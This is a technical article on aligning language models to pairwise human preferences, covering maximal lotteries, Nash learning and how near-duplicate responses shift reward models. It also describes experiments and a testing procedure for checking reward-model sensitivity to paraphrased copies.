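*Jackpot!* argues that the property also matters for sets of good responses, such as summaries of the French Revolution, even if no single text is likely to win a majority against every other possible text. The Smith set is the smallest group whose members each beat every response outside it by majority vote. It always exists, and a maximal lottery gives probability only to its members.

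### Nash learning

Calculating a maximal lottery directly requires a list of all the responses, which a developer doesn't have for open-ended text. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Munos and others instead train a policy towards the lottery. They treat preference training as a game in which two policies respond to the same prompt, and the one whose response annotators prefer wins. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither policy could win more often by changing while the other stayed the same.

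*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that the equilibrium of this game is the maximal lottery if indifferent annotators choose at random. With ties counted as half a win, the margin is $M(x,y) = 2P(x \succ y) - 1$. Doubling the payoffs and subtracting 1 doesn't change which strategy is best, so the win-rate game and the margin game have the same solutions.

Swamy and others proposed a self-play method in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). *Jackpot!* uses a version with these steps:

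1. Draw several responses to a prompt from the current policy.
2. Score each one by its average win rate against the others.
3. Update the policy by reinforcement learning with these scores, and repeat.
4. At the end, use an equal mixture of the policies from all the rounds.

Every round therefore uses average win rates, much like the standard fit, but the opponents come from the current policy. If duplicates of c make up half the samples at first, they have a large influence on the scores. That influence shrinks as the policy learns to write c less often. The last step uses a mixture because policies can keep moving around a majority cycle without settling.

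*Jackpot!* compared this method with a standard reward model and policy training, using Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and 2,048 synthetic comparisons between colours. In the main test, three of five simulated voters ranked blue above red above green, and two ranked red above green above blue. These are the rankings from the five-voter Borda election, with colours in place of letters. Every voter prefers red to green, so the two are not exact clones, but they are clones in Tideman's sense. Adding green moved the standard policy from blue to red, while the self-play policy chose blue almost every time, with or without green.

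In another test, the simulated voters' preferences formed a symmetrical cycle. The self-play policy gave each colour about a third of the time, while standard training happened to settle on green alone.

These results agree with the theory, but they come from a very easy case. The policy chose among only three words, and the team drew 10% of each batch evenly from them so that it kept trying all three. The preference function was a table of win rates calculated from the dataset, and the runs had no initial KL penalty. The experiments do not show how self-play performs with hundreds of paraphrases when a neural network has to predict their win rates.

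### Inexact copies

Halpern and colleagues point out that exact clones do not change a maximal lottery but a near-duplicate can, however close it is to the original. This seems like a serious weakness for text, where exact copies are rare.

The lottery is unstable mostly in how it splits probability within a group of near-duplicates. Suppose c′ has the same win rates as c against a and b, but 50.1% of annotators prefer it to c. The lottery then gives c′ the full 42% and c nothing. If 50.1% prefer c instead, c gets the full 42%. Composition consistency makes this jump unavoidable, because a majority, however narrow, decides between two candidates. The jump does little harm, since annotators hardly care which of the two texts the policy writes.

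The group's total probability is much more stable. Suppose c′ does 1 percentage point better than c against a and 1 point worse against b, and annotators are evenly split between c and c′. The maximal lottery is now 43% for a, 17% for b and 40% for c′. The probability of c has dropped from 42% to zero, but the total for c and c′ has fallen by only 2.4 points.

If no margin differs by more than $\varepsilon$ from its value with an exact copy, then adding up the maximal lottery's probabilities within each group of near-duplicates gives a lottery over the original responses that loses to none of them by more than $\varepsilon$. When the original maximal lottery is unique, any lottery with this property is close to it for small $\varepsilon$, so the totals approach their original values as the near-duplicate approaches an exact copy.

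The exception is a tie. If annotators are split exactly evenly between a and b, every mixture of the two is a maximal lottery. If a new version of a is then added that beats both b and the original a 50.1% of the time, the only maximal lottery gives the new version all the probability. A developer who had been using an even mixture would lose b because of a difference of 0.1 percentage points. Exact ties are unlikely in data, but estimated win rates near 50% cause much the same problem, because a little noise can determine which response gets all the probability.

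Near-duplicates also make careless labelling more visible. Annotators have little reason to prefer either of two paraphrases, so a habit of picking whichever comes first could determine how their choices split. Showing the two responses in random order removes this bias. Without randomisation, the bias would mostly distort the preference between the paraphrases if it affected both equally in comparisons with other responses.

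### Costs of training on pairwise preferences

A maximal lottery gives different answers to people who ask the same question. In the three-response example, it gives c almost three times as often as b, although 64% of annotators prefer b to c. This may be acceptable for restaurant tips or questions of taste, where the variety reflects real disagreement, but it would be harder to defend for medical advice. Language models already give varied answers at ordinary temperatures, but a developer who lowers the temperature at deployment no longer samples from the lottery that training produced.

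Independence of clones does not guarantee that people like the result, either. If each annotator in the example values their best response at 1, their middle one at 0.5 and their worst at 0, the average reward is 0.55 for a, 0.50 for b and 0.45 for c. The maximal lottery averages 0.50. The policy trained on the standard rewards, with a penalty of 0.1, averages 0.53 before the copy of c is added and 0.51 after. So the standard method does slightly better here, even with the duplicate.

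The argument for lotteries on average reward is about the worst case. Halpern and colleagues describe results by Gölz and others on a method's distortion, which is the highest average reward any policy could achieve divided by the average that the method's policy achieves, in the least favourable population that fits the comparisons. Let $\eta$ measure how sharply annotators' choices respond to their rewards, so that someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one with probability $\sigma(\eta)$. For large $\eta$, the distortion of a maximal lottery is at most about $\eta/2$, and no method that uses only anonymous comparisons can guarantee less. Without a KL penalty, the standard method's distortion is at least about $\eta$. A better worst-case guarantee is little evidence of how a method performs in an ordinary population. In the example, $\eta$ is 4.6, but the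 lottery's actual ratio is only 0.55/0.50, or 1.1.

Nash learning also requires a model that predicts the win rate for any pair of responses. Scoring eight samples with a reward model takes eight evaluations, while comparing every pair takes 28. Most public datasets have only one pair per prompt, so nearly all the win rates used in training are predictions for pairs that were never labeled. In theory, the learned policy doesn't depend on the comparison distribution, but only if these predictions are accurate. A preference model with limited capacity will fit the most frequent kinds of comparison best, so duplicates can still influence the policy through the model's errors.

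The KL penalty brings back the other effect of duplicates. In practice, developers subtract a penalty for each policy's distance from the reference, with strength $\tau$. At the equilibrium of this modified game, the policy satisfies

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{P(y \succ \pi)/\tau},$$

where $P(y \succ \pi)$ is the chance that annotators prefer $y$ to a response from the policy itself. The formula resembles the one for standard training, with a win rate against the policy's own responses in place of the reward. Exact clones have the same win rate, so the group's total again depends on its total probability under the reference policy.

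The next table compares the methods in the three-response example. Each cell gives the percentages for a, b and all versions of c, rounded to whole numbers. In the first two columns of results, c has a third of the reference probability in total. In the last, each of the four texts has a quarter.

| Method | No copy | Copy of c in the comparisons | Copy also has its own reference probability |
|---|---|---|---|
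| Standard rewards, penalty 0.1 | 72, 22, 6 | 25, 68, 7 | 24, 64, 13 |
| Maximal lottery | 42, 15, 42 | 42, 15, 42 | 42, 15, 42 |
| Nash learning, penalty 0.1 | 44, 28, 29 | 44, 28, 29 | 31, 29, 40 |

The two penalties are not equally strong, because one applies to rewards and the other to win rates. When Nash learning includes the penalty, the copy's presence in the comparisons has no effect, but the additional reference probability still moves 11 percentage points to c. Developers who use Nash learning with the penalty therefore still have to look for duplicates in the data used to train the reference policy.

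An advantage of the penalty is that the modified game always has a unique equilibrium, so probabilities no longer jump when a near-duplicate has a slightly different win rate. If c and c′ start with equal reference probability and their win rates against the policy differ by 1 percentage point, a penalty of 0.1 makes the better one only 1.1 times as likely as the other.

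## Testing a reward model by adding duplicates

A neural network trained on noisy choices might be more or less sensitive to duplicates than the theorems suggest. Developers can test this by adding near-duplicates to the data, retraining the reward model and comparing the rewards. Procaccia and colleagues ran one such test on descriptions of Paris.

### The Paris experiment

They had OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini write brief descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance. The same model then stood in for the annotators, playing three types of tourist:

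| Topic | Type 1 (40%) | Type 2 (30%) | Type 3 (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | Really likes | Mildly interested | Very uninterested |
| Art | Mildly interested | Very uninterested | Really likes |
| Food | Very uninterested | Really likes | Mildly interested |

These tastes reproduce the three-response counterexample, with romance in place of a, art in place of b and food in place of c.

For each comparison in the first dataset, the researchers drew two topics at random, sometimes the same one twice, and generated a new description for each. They then drew a type of tourist and gave the model that tourist's tastes, the two descriptions and an instruction to reply with only "(1)" or "(2)". For the second dataset, they added a fourth topic, restaurants. The tourists' tastes still covered only romance, art and food, so a tourist who liked food should have valued a description of restaurants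 about as much as one of food.

Both datasets have 1,000 comparisons, but they differ in their mix of topics. Descriptions of food or restaurants make up a third of the candidates in the first dataset and half in the second.

The reward model was a two-layer network with hidden layers of 32 units. Its inputs were the 1,500-component vectors described earlier, from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. The researchers trained it for 500 steps in batches of 512 comparisons and averaged the results of 20 runs. They fitted the model to each dataset with the standard loss and again with Voronoi weights.

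With the standard loss, romance had the highest average reward in the first dataset and art had the highest in the second. With the weights, each topic's average reward was roughly the same in both datasets. In the narrower of the two response spaces, the weighted fit ranked romance first in both datasets.

Average win rates explain the reversal. If each tourist always chooses the topic they like better, romance beats art 70% of the time, art beats food 70% of the time, and food beats romance 60% of the time. Romance leads art by 3.3 percentage points in average win rate when food makes up a third of the candidates, but trails by 5 points when food makes up half. The order changes when food exceeds 40% of the candidates.

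### How strong the evidence is

The sampling error is larger than Procaccia and colleagues suggest when they argue that their datasets are large enough to rule out random variation in the data or the training as the only cause of the change. On average, only 222 comparisons in the first dataset and 125 in the second compare romance with art. If the tourists choose as described above, the standard error of romance's lead is about 2.5 points in the first dataset and 3 points in the second. In about one in seven such pairs of datasets, romance would not lead in the first or art would not lead in the second.

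The 20 runs don't reduce this error, because they apparently repeat the training on the same two datasets. The reversal is still credible, since the theory predicts it, but new datasets would strengthen the evidence. With 4,000 comparisons in each dataset, only about one pair of datasets in 200 would fail to show the reversal.

It is harder to tell why the weighted fit was stable. Procaccia and colleagues don't list the total weight of each topic, so it is unclear whether the weights brought the combined share of food and restaurants below 40%. They also reduced the vectors separately for each dataset, so the two sets of weights are based on different coordinates.

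The network has roughly 50 parameters per comparison, and each description appears in only one comparison, so with enough training it could fit almost every choice separately. Once the network fits a comparison, that comparison adds almost nothing to the loss, whatever its weight. Weights therefore have their full effect only if developers stop training early or limit the fit in some other way.

The experiment shows that duplicates can change which topic a neural reward model ranks first. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the researchers chose both the tastes and the mix of topics to match the counterexample. They acknowledge this and add that answers to a plain request to describe Paris might not divide so sharply into topics. The choices also came from a language model rather than people.

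### Choosing what to copy

Nobody appears to have published such a test on human preference data. To run one, a developer first sorts the responses into groups, across prompts if necessary, and calculates how often each group beats each of the others.

The developer looks for pairs of groups whose win rates cross and, for each pair, copies the opponent against which the lower-ranked group has its largest advantage over the other. In the Paris data, art ranks second but does much better than romance against food, so the developer would copy food. This should narrow romance's lead, while copying art should widen it. Testing both helps rule out a general problem with training on repetitive text, which would be unlikely to move the same gap in opposite directions.

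The developer should also check a pair of groups in which one does at least as well as the other against every opponent. If adding duplicates reverses the ranking of this pair, average win rates are not the cause.

Win rates can appear to cross by chance, especially if the developer searches many groups for examples. One safeguard is to choose the pairs using half of the prompts and run the test on the other half.

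### Making and labelling the copies

A language model can write the copies by paraphrasing responses in the chosen group. Before using them, the developer should ask annotators to compare some paraphrases with their originals, in random order and without saying which is which. Annotators should choose each about half the time, and both versions should win equally often when compared with the same other responses.

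The copies then need labels, and reusing the old ones is cheaper than collecting new ones. If a description of food beat a description of art, the developer records that its paraphrase beat that description of art too. Reusing labels also makes the test more precise, because the fits with and without copies share the same sampling errors. For 1,000 comparisons like those in the Paris experiment, the standard error of the change in romance's lead is 3.9 points with two independent datasets, but 0.9 points if the developer doubles food in the first dataset and reuses the labels.

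Reused labels also repeat every mistake in the originals, and they credit a clumsy paraphrase with every comparison the original text won. New labels avoid both problems but add noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets of human preference scores, and finds systematic inconsistencies in people's answers, so a new label may contradict the old one only because the annotator answered differently the second time.

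A developer can distinguish the two explanations by collecting a small sample of new labels. Annotators label some of the paraphrased comparisons and relabel the same number of unchanged ones. If they disagree with the old labels more often on the paraphrased comparisons, the paraphrasing has probably changed something they care about.

### Doses and a control

Adding the copies in several batches is a stronger test than adding them all at once, because the theory predicts how much each batch should change the result. The next table shows romance's lead over art in average win rate, in percentage points, for tourists who always choose the topic they like better. A negative number means art is ahead.

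| Versions of each copied response | Food copied | Art copied | All topics copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no copies) | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 2 | −5.0 | 7.5 | 3.3 |
| 3 | −10.0 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| 4 | −13.3 | 11.7 | 3.3 |

Adding copies also adds comparisons, which can improve the fit or, if they repeat old labels, encourage the network to memorise those labels. The control in the last column therefore adds the same number of comparisons without changing the mix of topics. For example, doubling food in the first Paris dataset adds about 444 comparisons between food and another topic. The control adds 444 comparisons spread evenly over the three pairs of topics, with one response in each comparison paraphrased.

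Another way to separate the effect of the mix from that of the amount of data is to keep the total number of comparisons fixed, as Procaccia and colleagues did. But this leaves fewer comparisons between the two groups of interest. In their second dataset, the expected number of comparisons between romance and art fell by almost half.

The paraphrases may also share a style. If only the food group contains paraphrases, the network could learn to treat that style as a sign of food. To prevent this, the developer can replace some responses in every group with paraphrases before adding any copies.

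The developer should train on every version of the dataset for the same number of steps and with the same set of random seeds. Comparing seeds shows only the variation that comes from training, so the developer also needs to repeat the test on resampled prompts. A difference between the test and the control means little if two runs on the same data differ by as much.

### Measuring the change

All the reward models should score the same held-out responses. Since annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, each prompt's rewards include an arbitrary constant. The developer can remove it by subtracting the average reward of that prompt's original responses. This average must exclude the copies, because including them would shift the baseline.

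Removing a single constant for the whole dataset would not be enough. *Poolwise* (2026) tried to predict reward models' scores from the text and embeddings of the responses, and between 26% and 55% of the variation it could not predict was between prompts.

Three measurements then cover most of what a developer needs to know:

1. **Order reversals.** Count the pairs of groups, and the pairs of individual responses, that change order. Compare the count with the number of reversals between two runs on the same data.
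2. **Reward gaps.** Record how far the difference in reward between two groups moves. This can reveal an effect at doses too small to reverse the order.
3. **Shares of the policy's answers.** Sort a sample of outputs into the same groups and count them. With 400 outputs for a prompt, the standard error of a group's share is at most 2.5 points.

The developer can sometimes make the last measurement without training a policy, by sampling responses from the reference policy, scoring them with each reward model and weighting each one by $e^{\beta r}$. A group's share of the total weight estimates its share under the ideal policy. When $\beta$ is large, a few responses have most of the weight and the estimate becomes unreliable, so the developer has to train the policy and sample from it.

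Accuracy on held-out comparisons is a poor substitute for these measurements. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, corrupted increasing shares of the training labels for reward models with 86 million to 2 billion parameters. Corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels halved the reward signal but hardly changed pairwise accuracy. Wu studied wrong labels, not duplicates, but a reversal that affects a few groups could also leave pairwise accuracy almost unchanged.

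### Do paraphrases get equal rewards?

Robustness to approximate clones also requires a response and its near-duplicate to get almost the same reward. A developer can test this on a finished reward model by scoring responses and their paraphrases, then comparing the difference within each pair to the usual gap between distinct answers to the same prompt. A difference of 0.3 matters much more if distinct answers are typically 0.5 apart than if they are 5 apart.

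A language model used as a judge may give the same text different scores when it rates it twice. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) therefore divides the variance of the scores across versions with the same meaning by the variance across exact repeats. A ratio above 1 means scores vary more when the presentation changes than when the same text is rated again. An ordinary reward model gives a text the same score every time, so its developer could divide by the variance between retrained models instead.

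In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested ten leading reward models on reworded versions of RewardBench, a benchmark of prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. They had Llama 3 70B paraphrase the prompt and both responses, then checked whether each reward model still preferred the better response. Accuracy fell from 91% to 75% for Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model, from 83% to 68% for its 27-billion-parameter model, and from 88% to 80% for InternLM's 20-billion-parameter model.

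Another of their tests, which comes closer to exact clones, replaced letters with characters that look the same or nearly the same, such as a Cyrillic "е" for a Latin "e". A person would read the same text, but the InternLM model's accuracy fell from 88% to 53%, barely better than guessing.

These figures measure whether responses keep their order after paraphrasing, not whether paraphrases get equal rewards. A reward model that added 3 points to every paraphrase would keep its accuracy but fail the clone test badly. Wu and colleagues found large changes in the rewards, including for some rewordings that hardly affected accuracy. Some of the lost accuracy may be legitimate, because they could not guarantee that every paraphrase kept the original meaning.

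They also tried a remedy. During training, they added a penalty of

$$\alpha\,\big(r(x, y) - r(x, \tilde y)\big)^2,$$

where $\tilde y$ is a paraphrase of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. On ordinary chat, the loss of accuracy after paraphrasing shrank from 5.0 points to 1.4. On harder chat questions it hardly changed, from 6.6 to 6.4, and on reasoning it rose slightly. The penalty also reduced accuracy on the original chat examples from 93.6% to 90.5%. Even so, when the researchers used the reward models to pick the best of 64 responses, or to choose responses for fine-tuning, a language-model judge preferred the results from the penalised model in up to 59% of cases.

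The penalty does not stop duplicates from affecting other responses, because copies change the mix of responses that the others are compared against, even if they get exactly the same reward as the original. Wu and colleagues trained on ratings of individual responses, so their experiments did not involve this effect.

Paraphrases pose a particular problem for DPO, in which the reward comes from the policy's own probabilities. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared such implicit reward models with separate ones trained on the same data. In a controlled test, both were trained to prefer four responses that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed. Both were perfectly accurate on those responses, and the separate models remained so on paraphrases, but the implicit ones were right about paraphrases only about 2% of the time.

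A score of 2% is far worse than guessing, so the implicit reward models had learned the opposite preference for the new wordings. The probabilities of the possible next tokens add up to 1, so raising the probability of one wording can lower the probability of another with the same meaning. A separate reward model calculates its score from an internal representation of the whole response, and responses with similar meanings tend to have similar representations.

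The difference was much smaller on real data. When trained on UltraFeedback and tested on paraphrased or translated responses, the separate reward models averaged 66.5% accuracy and the implicit ones 60.2%. The implicit models were more accurate on maths and code, at 72.0% against 62.1%, so the result is not a general argument against DPO.

Prompts can have near-duplicates too. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that judge from images whether a robot has carried out an instruction. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Scout changed their verdicts on more than half of the recordings when the instruction was reworded to describe the goal instead of the action, or the reverse. Models trained specifically to give rewards were more consistent.

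### Reading the results

The combination of changes points to the cause and suggests what to try next.

| Result | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The watched pair moves as predicted, but the control does not | Copies change the mix of opponents | Pool the comparisons or weight the responses |
| The test and the control move by similar amounts | More data, or overfitting | Collect more labels or limit the fit, then repeat the test |
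| A pair reverses although its win rates do not cross | The reward model is too simple, or has learned the paraphraser's style | Use a more flexible reward model or a different paraphraser |
| Paraphrases get clearly different rewards | The reward depends on surface wording | Penalise the differences, or try a separate reward model if using DPO |
| Rewards barely move, but the policy's answers do | The KL penalty is weak, or copies have entered the fine-tuning data | Strengthen the penalty or remove the copies from the fine-tuning data |
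| The weighted fit moves as well | The features place copies too far apart, or the response space changes with the data | Change the features or fix the space in advance |

Several causes can act at once. If rewards depend on surface wording and copies also change the mix of opponents, the developer needs both a penalty for paraphrases and a correction for the mix.

If adding the copies doesn't change a lead, the developer should compare that result with the predicted change. Suppose that, based on the win rates, the lead should change by 8 points. A measured change of zero with a standard error of 1 point is then strong evidence that this reward model does not follow average win rates on these groups. If the predicted change is only 1 point, the same measurement is almost no evidence either way.

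After applying a remedy, the developer should repeat the test at the same doses. A weighted fit with copies should be compared with a weighted fit without them, because weighting changes the rewards even when the data contain no added copies. The developer also has to check how well the corrected rewards predict annotators' choices between responses from different groups, because a reward model that gave every response a reward of zero would pass every test for duplicates. This check should count each pair of groups equally so that the copies don't dominate the result.
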